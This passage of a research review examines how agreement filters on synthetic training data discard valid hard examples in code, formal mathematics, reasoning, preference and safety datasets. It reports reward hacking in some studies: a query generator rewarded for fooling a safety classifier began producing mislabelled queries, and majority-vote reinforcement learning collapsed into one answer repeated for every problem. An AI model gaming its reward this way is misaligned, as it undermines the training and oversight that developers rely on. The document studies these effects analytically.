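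Agreement between the model-written and expert tests was also very low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.07, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The junior and senior experts' tests agreed much better, at 0.77. If the 0.07 and the 49% refer to the same expert tests, then about 57% of the programs that passed the model-written tests also passed the experts' tests, as did 49% of those that failed the model-written tests. The filter would then be removing correct programs at nearly the same rate as incorrect ones.

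Errors in the model-written tests don't seem to explain most of the disagreement, because kappa rose only to 0.09 when the researchers restricted the comparison to programs whose model-written tests the experts had judged correct. Some of the disagreement may come from the experts' tests, which could have missed bugs that the model's tests caught. If so, 49% overestimates the share of correct programs discarded. The figure also comes from the simplest of the three kinds of test the researchers tried. Nobody rated the difficulty of these 100 programs, so the figure is evidence that the filter discards many correct programs, but not that it discards hard ones more often than easy ones.

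The kind of check also heavily affects which programs survive. The researchers had two language models pick out correct solutions by reading them, and each model's selection overlapped by only about a third with that of a more thorough set of tests. The resulting training data was about equally good. Failing one of these checks is therefore weak evidence that a program would not have been useful, which is also why the paper favours looser pass thresholds when the tests are good enough.

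*InfoSynth* (2026), a method for generating coding benchmarks, describes the discarded problems but doesn't count them. They look more like hard problems than broken ones. Models struggled when several constraints interacted or when a solution had to stay consistent across all its parts, and they got stuck on local bug fixes when the overall design was at fault. In other cases, a model derived the correct symbolic solution but failed to produce numerical test cases, so the filter discarded the problem.

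### Translating mathematics for a computer

The most careful recent measurements come from work on formalisation, which means translating ordinary mathematical statements into a language such as Lean, in which a computer can check proofs. Lean can check that a translated statement is well formed but not that it means the same as the English original, so developers again use models to check the meaning.

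In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested an agreement filter with two judges. An agent built on GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university textbooks, and 198 of the translations were well formed. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded each of these out of 10 for faithfulness to the original. The filter kept a translation only if both models gave it at least 9, which left 131.

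Three mathematical reviewers who didn't know the judges' grades read all 67 rejected translations, and a majority considered 13 of them faithful. An expert read 70 of the accepted translations and found 67 faithful. If that rate holds for all 131 accepted translations, the filter kept about 125 faithful ones and discarded 13. That is a loss of about 9%, which is low compared with the round trips above.

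Zhang and colleagues then used GPT-5.2 to judge translations by two newer and much better models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It accepted 378 and rejected 54. Claude Opus 5.5, which could run checks in Lean, and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the rejections. They attributed only 4 to the translation, 32 to the judge, 11 to false or ambiguous textbook statements, and 7 to the judge, the textbook statement, or both. If nearly all of the accepted translations were faithful, the judge was still rejecting only about 8% or 9% of the faithful ones. But the rejected pool had changed from mostly errors to mostly good work.

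One could object that Claude Opus 5.5 was reviewing its own translations. On a set that people had already labelled, the same procedure missed about one error in six. Even allowing for misses at that rate, Zhang and colleagues estimate that there are only about 5 real errors among the 54. Lean proofs also showed, without relying on a reviewer, that nine pairs of translations were logically equivalent even though GPT-5.2 had graded them differently.

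Simple arithmetic explains the reversal. Let *e* be the share of generated examples that are invalid, *m* the rate at which the filter accepts invalid ones, and *f* the rate at which it rejects valid ones. The share of rejections that are real errors is

*e*(1 − *m*) / [*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*]

With *f* and *m* both at 10%, 79% of rejected examples are invalid if 30% of all examples are invalid, but only 8% are if 1% of all examples are invalid. So as the generator improves, a filter whose error rates haven't changed can start rejecting mostly valid examples. A developer who audited the rejected pool a year ago and found mostly invalid examples can't assume that is still true.

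Not all of these lost translations were hard. According to the review, GPT-5.2 tended to reject translations that were equivalent to the standard one but written in an unusual way. It also scored inconsistently, in one case giving 10 to one model's translation and 2 to an essentially identical one from the other model.

Round trips are also common in formalisation. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) had one model translate a formal statement back into English without seeing the original, and another compare the two English versions. They tested this on 3,234 examples in four formal languages, including unaltered translations from existing benchmarks that were presumed faithful. The round trip rejected 5% to 22% of the unaltered translations, depending on the language. A single judge that saw the original beside the formal statement, with the same guidance on what to ignore,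 rejected 8% to 30%.

So the round trip lost fewer valid examples than the direct comparison, though in Lean it also caught fewer faulty ones (88.4%, against 95.9% for the direct comparison). An earlier test favored the direct judge. Amster and colleagues report that in Mathesis, a 2025 system for proving theorems from ordinary language, the direct judge had an F1 score of 0.85 and the round trip 0.65. That test used an older model, DeepSeek-V3, and statements that a model had written. F1 also combines both kinds of mistake, so we can't tell from it whether the round trip did worse because it rejected valid statements or because it accepted faulty ones.

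Amster and colleagues also rewrote faithful statements in clumsier forms that were equivalent by construction, for example by adding a double negation. The round trip wrongly rejected between 10% and 23% of these.

A longer round trip has more steps that can go wrong. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) translated Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, then back into English, then into logic again, and used a solver to test whether the two logical versions were equivalent. The solver makes the comparison reliable, but a faithful first translation can still fail the test because of an error in either later step. The chances of success at each step multiply, as they did for programs that had to pass several tests, so rules that are harder to translate should fail more often. Amrollahi and colleagues therefore try to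 find and repair the step that failed instead of discarding the rule.

How well models write a formal language can matter as much as the mathematics. *ITPEval* (2026) tested round-trip translation of the same 100 theorems with five models and four formal languages, checking only that the formal statements were well formed at both ends. About a third of the outputs passed in Rocq and HOL Light, but only about 11% did in Lean 4. Some outputs failed at the first translation, before there was a valid statement to reject, so the failure rates are not false-rejection rates. The results still show that the same theorem can pass a filter more easily in one formal language than in another.

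### What counts as hard, and what counts as valid

The percentages in these studies estimate different quantities because the studies test validity in different ways. Most of the percentages are also reported without a measure of difficulty.

| Examples | Filter | Evidence of validity | Measure of difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with human-chosen answers | Round trip | The answer is good; the question is unchecked | None |
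| Questions modelled on ones that fooled models | Round trip with six models | Researchers read 30 | The style of the questions |
| MetaMathQA | Rejection sampling with known answers | People wrote and solved the problems | Human grades, 1 to 5 |
| Programs, one to four tests | Model-written tests | None beyond the tests | A model's rating, 1 to 5 |
| 300 reviewed programs | Model-written tests | Experts' tests | None |
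| Textbook statements in Lean | Two judges | Majority of three reviewers | None |
| Benchmark statements in four languages | Round trip through English | Benchmark labels, or proof of equivalence | None |

Only the MetaMathQA audit has good evidence in both columns, and its filter was not an agreement filter. For agreement filters, the closest to a direct measurement is the estimate of about half for questions meant to be difficult, which rests on 30 readings. The losses of 5% to 22% in formalisation have better evidence of validity, but they are averages over easy and hard statements. An average loss of 9% could mean 9% at every level of difficulty, or 2% of the easy statements and 30% of the hard ones. An even loss does occur, since Chang and colleagues' filter discarded a fifth of the valid pairs with almost no change in annotators' confidence.

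Human grades are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because a problem that people find hard may be routine for a model. Tong and colleagues also used a model's failure rate, the share of its responses that are wrong, which is closer to what a filter measures. This works when the answers are known to be right. With synthetic labels, failure rate can't distinguish the hardest questions from mislabeled ones, because a question with the wrong answer attached also has a failure rate near 100%.

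Validity can be just as hard to determine. According to one textbook statement that Zhang and colleagues used, a nonempty set of square matrices closed under products and inverses must contain the identity matrix. The Lean translation is almost identical in wording, but Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the zero matrix satisfies every condition without containing the identity. The translation is therefore false, for a reason unrelated to the textbook's meaning. Gemini gave it 10 and GPT-5.2 gave it 6, while the three reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2. Across 69 rejected translations, any two reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75%, so even an expert count of the valid ones depends noticeably on who reviews them.

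## Does a model trained without the hard cases do worse?

Removing valid hard examples from the training data doesn't necessarily make the model worse. It might learn what it needs from easier examples, or gain more from cleaner labels than it loses from missing the hard ones. A clean test would filter one pool of examples, then train one model on those that passed and another on an equally large set that included the valid hard examples the filter discarded. Bartolo and colleagues came close when they compared relabelling with the strict round trip on sets of equal size, and relabelling kept a small lead on the hardest questions. Most other experiments on reasoning and code vary only one factor, such as difficulty or correctness, so none of them settles the question alone.

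### Same size, different difficulty

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* provides the most direct test of difficulty in code. It compares two sets of 70,000 synthetic problems with solutions. One set was 40% hard, 40% medium and 20% easy, and the other was 20% hard, 40% medium and 40% easy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the harder set solved 6 percentage points more problems at the first attempt than one trained on the easier set, averaged over six coding benchmarks.

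That is a large difference, given that the best filtered training set in another of the paper's experiments raised the score by only 7 points over the base model. The swap also changed only about 14,000 of the nearly 150,000 examples, because every training run included the same 70,000 public programming examples and a small share of other tasks.

However, this experiment varied only the difficulty of the problems. To find enough hard ones, the researchers loosened the filter for both sets and accepted solutions that passed 60% of their tests. The result therefore measures the effect of a shift in the mix of easy and hard problems, not of strict filtering. A filter could plausibly cause a shift of this size, since the hypothetical one in the pool of 1,000 lowered the share of hard questions among the valid ones by 22 points. The difficulty ratings also came from the same model as before,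 which saw the solutions as well as the problems.

Havrilla, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQ*, ran a similar test in mathematics and measured difficulty by pass rate. A 27-billion-parameter model wrote 300,000 problems with answers, and a 9-billion-parameter model tried each one 16 times. The team dropped problems on which the smaller model matched the intended answer less than 10% or more than 90% of the time. About 150,000 remained, and the team paired each with one of the smaller model's matching solutions. They then trained the smaller model on sets drawn from these problems, with average pass rates from 0.8 (easiest) to 0.2 (hardest). With 32,768 examples, the hardest set beat the easiest by more than 2.5 points on the MATH test. Harder sets also did better at 8,192 examples, but not reliably below that.

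Every problem in these sets had already passed a lenient agreement filter, which required only 2 matching answers out of 16. The experiment is therefore evidence for favouring hard problems among those a model sometimes solves, but it provides no evidence about problems the model never solved.

The number of hard examples may matter more than their share. In a separate experiment, Havrilla and colleagues trained on all the matching solutions to each problem, so easy problems supplied more examples than hard ones. They then removed three-quarters of the solutions to easy problems. This helped very slightly when they started from 100,000 generated problems, but hurt when they started from 300,000. They argue that a large enough set already contains plenty of hard examples, so the extra easy ones do no damage. If so, a developer can offset some of a filter's bias by generating more data, at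 least for problems the filter occasionally accepts.

### Repeated self-training

Ding and colleagues found that solutions to hard problems became scarcer over repeated rounds, and they also tracked how well the models performed. They used rejection sampling with known answers, so wrong labels were not a factor. In the first round, they trained each model on human-written solutions. In every later round, the latest model attempted the same problems several times, and the team trained a fresh copy of the original pretrained model on the correct attempts.

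With only one or two attempts per problem, three of the four models ended up worse than after the first round. They improved when given more attempts, but stopped improving after the third round. Compared with the human-written solutions, the self-generated ones came from easier problems, were shorter, and had lower perplexity, meaning the text was more predictable to a language model.

To test whether the missing problems hurt performance, Ding and colleagues added a reference solution for each problem on which every attempt had failed. Results improved across different models and numbers of attempts. This is good evidence that leaving out those problems did harm, but not conclusive, because the added solutions were human-written and made the training set larger, either of which could also have helped.

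Extra attempts avoid the first of those problems, since the model still writes all the solutions. The scores in the table are averages over three mathematics tests. For the last column, the model had as many as 64 more attempts at each problem it had got right less than half the time.

| Model | Problems solved with 8 attempts | Score, human solutions | Score, 8 attempts | Score, extra attempts |
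|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.6% | 21.0 | 21.5 | 23.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.9% | 28.3 | 25.2 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.6% | 37.3 | 36.9 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 79.8% | 50.0 | 52.2 | 54.0 |

All four models gained between 1.3 and 3.0 points from the extra attempts, though Mistral's gain only offset its earlier loss. Raising the limit to 128 attempts solved still more problems but lowered the scores of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Math. Covering more of the hard problems therefore helps only up to a point, perhaps because the rarest solutions are of lower quality. Ding and colleagues' own method gives the model hints instead of more attempts.

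### Can easy examples teach hard tasks?

There is also evidence that hard examples are often unnecessary. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, compared models on hard questions after easy training, hard training or none. They measured the share of the benefit of hard training that easy training also provides:

*(Easy − None) / (Hard − None)*

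Each term is a score on the hard questions. If a model scores 50% with no training, 60% after hard training and 58% after easy training, the measure is 80%.

For Llama 2 70B, it was usually between 70% and 100% on school science, college science, general-knowledge questions and grade-school mathematics. The team used several definitions of difficulty, such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. They suggest that the examples mostly draw out knowledge the model acquired in pretraining, and that easy examples do this about as well as hard ones.

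That explanation fits how little training data Hase and colleagues used, which was at most ten examples in a prompt, or 160 for most of the other methods. A model can't learn college physics from ten school questions, so the improvement must come largely from what it already knew. A developer who trains on hundreds of thousands of examples, however, usually hopes to teach the model something new. Transfer was also weaker when Hase and colleagues fine-tuned the model on grade-school mathematics, where it had to write out its reasoning.

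Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, challenge this optimistic result. They estimated difficulty from the answers of thousands of language models to six benchmarks. Their method comes from educational testing and assumes that a model with ability *θ* answers a question of difficulty *β* correctly with probability

*1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))*

Researchers sorted each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training on an easy level helped mainly on nearby levels. As the gap between the training and test levels grew, the benefit shrank, and accuracy sometimes fell below that of the same model without the extra training. Training only on hard questions didn't transfer reliably to easy ones either.

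The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Hase and colleagues measured the benefit of training on easy data as a fraction of the benefit of training on hard data, and that fraction can be high even when both benefits are small. On school science questions, for example, they found no difference between using easy and hard examples in the prompt, while Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain from training at any difficulty level.

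Their definitions of difficulty also differ. Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between most human measures of difficulty and difficulty for models, so many questions that people find hard are easy for models. The model-based measure is closer to what agreement filters remove, but the hardest level probably contains more than its share of mislabelled questions. Some levels were also small, with only about 76 questions in one benchmark.

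The training method also matters. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small problems about graphs (networks of nodes and edges) and tested them on larger ones. Plain supervised fine-tuning was the only method that didn't improve performance on the larger problems. Reinforcement learning worked best. In this method, a model produces its own responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

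### Problems that are already solved

Reinforcement learning has its own reason to need difficult problems. In a common version called GRPO, a model writes a group of responses to each problem, and training compares each response's reward with the group's average. If all the responses are right, or all are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. For a problem with pass rate *p* and a group of *G* independent responses, the chance of a mixed group is

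*1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G*

The probability that eight responses include both correct and incorrect answers is 99% for a problem with a pass rate of 0.5, 83% for 0.2, and 8% for 0.99 or 0.01. The most useful problems are therefore those that a model solves sometimes. A majority-vote filter with a threshold of one half would discard most problems with a pass rate of 0.2, unless a wrong answer reached the threshold.

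In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) trained three models with GRPO on a tenth of GSM8K, a set of 7,473 grade-school problems with human-written answers. The table shows the gain in test accuracy in percentage points.

| Model | Easiest tenth | Random tenth | Hardest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 29.5 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 34.9 | 39.4 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 36.2 | 37.3 |

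The random column matters most here because a biased filter moves a dataset from a random sample towards the easiest problems. That shift greatly reduced performance, while training on the hardest problems instead of a random sample added only 1 to 5 points. Mixed groups explain much of the difference. For Qwen3-4B, the responses had mixed results in 34% of training steps with the hardest tenth and in 4% with the easiest.

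These gains are suspiciously large, though. Since no score can exceed 100%, Qwen3-14B must have started below 61%, which is low for such a capable model on grade-school problems. Part of the improvement may have come from learning to give answers in the expected format.

*Chart-RL* (2026) found the same pattern on questions about charts. Training on hard tasks raised scores on two benchmarks from about 35 and 36 to 41, while training on easy tasks lowered both slightly. Accuracy on the easy training tasks had levelled off at around 90%, so the model had little left to learn from them.

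Hard problems stop helping when a model almost never solves them. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that such problems produce too few rewards to learn from, and that penalising the failures can make the model worse. *DRIVE* (2025) followed 175 programming problems during training and saw little progress on those the model rarely solved, though learning one hard problem sometimes helped with others. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that performance did improve on problems that earlier work had labelled unlearnable, but at about a third of the normal rate. So restoring the hardest examples may bring little benefit even when their labels are right.

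### What wrong solutions cost

All the problems in Pikus and colleagues' experiment had human-written answers. In a synthetic pool, the hardest tenth would contain many problems with wrong labels, so how much restoring it helped would depend on how much those errors hurt training.

*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* measured the effect of errors in training solutions while holding the problems fixed. For each of about 41,000 problems, the researchers kept one solution that did well on the tests and one that did badly. The better solutions passed 85% of their tests on average, and the worse ones passed 5%. Training on the better solutions led to scores 3 points higher than training on the worse ones. The true effect of errors may be larger, because model-written tests misjudge many programs. The comparison also left out problems for which the generating model couldn't produce both kinds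 of solution, and these included many of the hardest.

In Havrilla and colleagues' data, by contrast, errors seemed to do little harm. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash solve a sample of their synthetic problems and counted a problem as valid if Gemini's answer matched the intended one. Harder problems were valid much less often. Yet training on the harder sets, which presumably contained more errors, gave better results.

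These findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. The coding experiment changed only correctness. Havrilla and colleagues changed difficulty, and the number of errors rose with it, so their result combines the benefit of harder problems with the harm from extra errors. The net effect can be positive even if every error does some harm.

The two coding experiments allow a rough comparison between the harm from bad solutions and the benefit of hard problems. Training on mostly passing instead of mostly failing solutions raised the score by 3 points. If the loss is proportional to the share of bad solutions, increasing that share by 20 percentage points would lower the score by about 0.6 points. Increasing the share of hard problems by the same amount raised the score by 6 points. Even if the true loss were several times larger than 0.6 points, the harder mixture would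 still score higher. But the loss may not be proportional, and the two experiments used different sets of problems.

Some of the problems that Havrilla and colleagues labeled "invalid" may also be valid. Their check was itself an agreement filter, so it will sometimes have rejected a hard problem because Gemini got it wrong. The check also excluded problems with a pass rate below 0.1, which they had already dropped and where errors are likely to be most common.

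Errors did seem to matter when the hard problems served as starting points for new ones. Two versions of the method repeatedly did this, and both did worse than a version that always started from the original human-written problems. Havrilla and colleagues suspect that invalid problems produced more invalid problems. An error that does little harm in a single training set can therefore do more in a process that keeps building on it.

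Easy data is better for training than hard data when enough of the labels are wrong. Hase and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some of their training examples, making errors twice as common in the hard data as in the easy data. On college science questions, training on easy data worked better once about 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. If a filter can't distinguish hard examples from wrong ones, and errors are common, discarding both may be right.

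### Rewarding agreement

Agreement can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. The majority answer becomes the label for each problem, and training makes responses that match it more likely. Every problem stays in the dataset, but if the majority is wrong, the model learns the wrong answer.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model this way, with 32 responses per problem. At first it improved about as fast as the same model trained on true answers. On two of the three training sets it also reached about the same peak, roughly double the original score. On the third and hardest set, with about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then collapsed, while the reward rose sharply. By then the model was producing near-random text followed by almost the same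 final answer to every problem, which earns the highest possible reward because all the responses agree.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), a small model ended up answering "1" to nearly every problem. Its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose answer is 1.

Wrong majority answers are the main cause. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the majority answer drives a model towards whichever answer was most likely at the start, whether or not it is correct. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority is wrong much more often on harder problems. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) tested the effect of these wrong majorities by comparing ordinary majority-vote training with a version that ignored every problem whose majority answer was wrong. Ordinary training collapsed, while the version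 without those problems stayed stable.

GRPO can make this worse by giving the most weight to responses whose answer leads with the least agreement. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a fraction *f* of the responses gives the most common answer, each of them receives a weight of √((1 − *f*)/*f*). That weight is 0.33 when 90% agree and 1.73, about five times as large, when only 25% do. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) therefore recommends withholding the reward when no answer clearly leads.

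The number of problems matters too. Training on 128 or fewer was stable in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), while training on 512 or more led to models that earned high rewards without being right. To explain this, Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, analyses a simplified model in which every problem has two possible answers and three responses vote. If one of the answers has probability *p*, training changes its score at an average rate proportional to

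*p(1 − p)(2p − 1)*

This is positive above one half and negative below it, so each problem moves towards the answer that is already ahead. But the problems also share parameters, so every problem pushes on a shared preference, such as a tendency to answer with a certain number. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training and takes longer to settle. The shared preference grows at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of problems, so it has more time to become dominant. It can grow only while most problems are undecided, with *p* between about 0.21 and 0.79. In this simplified model, a system that starts confident enough never collapses.

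Peize Ding then trained a small neural network in the same way. Removing the shared preference prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The theory was less accurate at predicting which networks would collapse, and it underestimated the risk.

For this kind of training, a bias towards easy problems can be an advantage. Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on only the third of the competition problems where its answers agreed most. Training didn't collapse even after three passes through the data, and the results were comparable to training on the whole set with true answers. Training also stayed stable when they took the labels from the original model's votes and kept them unchanged. Both changes stop the model from revising uncertain labels to match its own changing answers.

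### When the loss matters more

Starting skill appears to matter more than model size. Hase and colleagues saw little change in transfer between models of 7 billion and 70 billion parameters, while Kordi and colleagues found transfer limited in models from 1 billion to 14 billion, so size doesn't explain their disagreement. But when Pikus and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, which started with a much lower score on GSM8K, it gained 36.5 points from training on the easiest tenth of the problems and 40.3 from the hardest. A weaker model therefore loses less from training on an easy dataset than a stronger one does, and a filter that was harmless for earlier models may hold back newer ones. Nearly all the models in these experiments are small and well behind the current best, so it is unclear how much a frontier model would lose.

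The harm also takes time to appear. Yu and colleagues got better results after a single round of filtering and training, and majority-vote rewards work well at first. Ding and colleagues' models stalled only after several rounds. A developer who compares filtered and unfiltered data after one round could reasonably choose the filter and still see harm in later rounds.

Finally, how much worse a model does depends on the test. Hase and colleagues tried even easier training data for college science questions. As examples in the prompt, eighth-grade questions provided 74% of the benefit of college-level ones, and third-grade questions provided 57%. Bartolo and colleagues' relabelling also helped most on the hardest questions. Evidence from very hard tests is thin, however. Pikus and colleagues report that results on a 2025 mathematics competition improved only with training on the hardest problems,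 but that test had 15 questions, so the improvement from 33.3% to 40.0% is one more question solved. If a developer filters the test questions the same way as the training data, few of the questions that would show the model doing worse will remain.

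## What happens to preference and safety training data?

Deciding whether one response is better than another, or whether a request is dangerous, takes judgement. This makes wrong labels harder to tell from correct but subtle ones than in mathematics, where someone can check the answer. Developers still filter preference and safety data by agreement, and the examples they lose may be the ones that would teach a model to handle unclear requests.

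### How the data trains a model

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. Some developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then train the language model to earn high scores. Others use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. DPO computes a score from the model's own probabilities. This score, the implicit reward for a response *y* to a prompt *x*, is

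*r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]*

where *π* is the model during training, *π₀* is a frozen copy from before training, and *β* is a constant. Let *Δ* be the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. Training widens this gap by minimising

*−log [1 / (1 + e^−Δ)]*

Reward models usually train on the same formula, with their own scores in place of the implicit rewards. Each pair's weight in training is proportional to 1 / (1 + *e^Δ*), which is 0.05 when *Δ* is 3, 0.5 when it is 0 and 0.95 when it is −3. A pair that the model ranks contrary to its label can therefore count about 20 times as much as one that it ranks in agreement with its label. Such pairs affect the model most, which helps if their labels are right and does harm if they are wrong.

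A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a separate model trained on examples labelled safe or unsafe to screen requests for harmful content. Developers use agreement filters on both preference and safety data.

### Harm that the judges miss

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter of this kind. The Apple team wanted to train a small classifier to recognise unsafe requests. They started from public datasets and human-written examples, including deliberately borderline ones, and used language models to expand these into a million queries, half labelled safe and half unsafe. One self-harm example asks for "songs for when everything feels pointless and empty", while another mentions suicide outright.

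Several models then judged each query, and the team took a majority vote. The team removed a query if the vote contradicted its label and the judges' confidence was above a threshold. It also removed any query labelled unsafe that the judges had not recognised as unsafe, apparently regardless of confidence. Under these rules, a low-confidence vote can remove a query labelled unsafe but not one labelled safe.

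This filter might remove a request for music to suit a bleak mood, because such a request is easy to mistake for an ordinary one. Suppose 800 of 1,000 unsafe queries are overt and 200 are disguised, and the judges recognise 98% of the overt ones and 40% of the disguised ones. The filter keeps 784 and 80, so the disguised share of the unsafe examples falls from 20% to 9%. The classifier also loses the examples that could have taught it to recognise queries the judges miss. Dropping these queries is still better than relabelling them as safe, which would teach the classifier to let them through.

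There are still good reasons to check the labels, because each one records what the generating model was supposed to write, and the model doesn't always comply. In a later experiment, Ilin and colleagues rewarded a generator for queries that the classifier got wrong. A mislabelled query earns the same reward as a difficult one, so the generator soon began writing unsafe queries when it was supposed to write safe ones, and vice versa. On ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, the classifier's F1 score was 0.57 without this reward step and 0.47 after two rounds of it.

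Ilin and colleagues did not test the judge rule on its own, so its effect on disguised harm is unknown. They did test a filter that removes examples the classifier still gets badly wrong after training. On HarmBench, a test set of only harmful prompts, F1 rose from 0.85 to 0.99. Since a classifier can't raise a false alarm on such a set, these scores imply that it caught 98% of the harmful prompts, up from 73%. F1 also rose on three other test sets, although on two of them a measure that covers all possible thresholds fell slightly. So removing hard examples doesn't always make a classifier worse at detecting harm. But the judges may make mistakes on different queries than the classifier does, and the scores don't separate disguised requests from overt ones.

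For another stage of training, the team dropped the 20% of examples with the highest loss, as likely errors, and then chose those with above-average loss from the rest. The 20% cutoff was a rule of thumb.

### When all the judges agree

Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*, had people check both what a filter kept and what it discarded. Their task was grammatical error correction, which has little to do with safety, but the filter is common for preference data. Three models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3) each had to pick the better of two corrections of the same sentence. All three agreed on 4,846 of 8,093 pairs (60%), and only those pairs were eligible for training.

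Four people then judged 50 of the unanimous pairs and 50 of the pairs on which the models had split two to one. Ryu and colleagues counted the humans as agreeing when at least three of the four preferred the same correction.

| | Kept (3–0) | Discarded (2–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus matched the models' majority | 24 | 11 |
| Consensus contradicted it | 7 | 8 |
| No consensus | 19 | 31 |

Where people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it for 77.4% of the kept pairs (24 of 31) and 57.9% of the discarded ones (11 of 19). With samples this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that unanimity selects clearer cases is stronger, because people reached a consensus on 62% of the kept pairs and 38% of the discarded ones.

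If these rates hold for all 8,093 pairs, the filter discarded about 43% of the labels that people would contradict, 23% of those they would confirm, and about half of the pairs on which people had no consensus. Its removal rate is only moderately higher for wrong labels than for right ones, and many wrong labels remain.

On a separate benchmark of human preferences, the three models' majority choice was right for 79.0% of pairs. Where all three agreed, they were right 83.1% of the time, but Claude Haiku 4.5 alone was right for 80.5% of pairs without any filter. For a developer with plenty of pairs, the extra 2.6 points of accuracy may be worth discarding two-fifths of the data, but discarding them is harder to justify if the lost pairs are rare or subtle. Ryu and colleagues compared the quality of the labels and did not report how a model would perform if it were also trained on the discarded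 pairs.

### Labels made for another purpose

Some preference data needs much heavier filtering. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, wanted pairs that would teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but found that the labels in two popular datasets were often unsuitable. In one example from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a user asks for a US senator's home address, and the chosen response begins "Sure" while the rejected one is a polite refusal. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the chosen response is the safer of the two but may still be harmful.

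The team had GPT-4o-mini classify every response as safe or unsafe and kept only the pairs in which the chosen response was safe and the rejected one was unsafe.

| | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 43,452 | 49,388 |
| Chosen response judged unsafe | 82.2% | 6.6% |
| Rejected response judged safe | 2.1% | 87.2% |
| Pairs kept | 6,962 (16.0%) | 3,969 (8.0%) |

The filter kept 11.8% of the pairs overall, and for this purpose the losses look largely justified. Training on the senator example would teach a model to comply when it should refuse. But few of the discarded pairs were inverted like this. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 84.0% of pairs failed at least one of the two requirements. The separate failure rates, 82.2% and 2.1%, add up to only slightly more than that, so only about 0.3% of pairs failed both. The same arithmetic gives about 1.8% for HH-RLHF. Nearly all the other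 discarded pairs had two unsafe responses or two safe ones. Two unsafe responses train the model towards the milder of two harmful answers, while two safe ones may teach it to be more helpful but not to refuse. Most of these pairs were probably labelled correctly, but for a different question from the one the filter tested.

The judge will also have made mistakes, probably mostly by calling unsafe responses safe. When two of the researchers labelled 200 responses from their later safety tests, GPT-4o-mini disagreed with them on 14, and in 13 of those it had called an unsafe response safe. Missing subtle harm in a rejected response removes a valid pair that could have taught the model what to avoid, while missing it in a chosen response lets harmful text into the training data as an example to imitate.

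Even a low error rate would matter here, because the judge labeled about 43,000 of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe. If 2% of those labels were wrong, the filter discarded up to 860 usable pairs, compared with the 3,969 it kept.

All of the main training runs used the cleaned data, so they don't show how much the cleaning helped. But Kumar and colleagues repeated part of their work on 45,175 pairs built from BeaverTails, a dataset with human safety labels. Llama 3 8B, trained on these pairs with ordinary DPO, gave harmful responses to 72% of the prompts in three safety benchmarks, compared with 22% after training on the much smaller cleaned set. The BeaverTails pairs covered only 4,617 prompts, which may explain part of the difference.

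### The case for dropping difficult pairs

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) make a stronger case for filtering, arguing that difficult pairs can harm a model even when their labels are right. Their method, Selective DPO, measures a pair's difficulty by its validation loss, which is how badly a model does on the pair without having trained on it. They split the data in half at random, train a model on each half, and compute each model's DPO loss on the other half. They repeat this with two more random splits and average the three losses for each pair. A low loss means that models trained on other pairs agree with the label, so the method is an agreement filter that uses a continuous score.

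The measure seems to capture something stable. Models from different families learned 300 test pairs in much the same order, whatever their training data, and average validation loss closely tracked that order.

Gao and colleagues kept the easiest half of UltraFeedback, a large set of preferences scored by models, and trained models on that half in order from easy to hard. They tested the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with GPT-4 Turbo's.

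| Model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, easiest half | Gain | Gain adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
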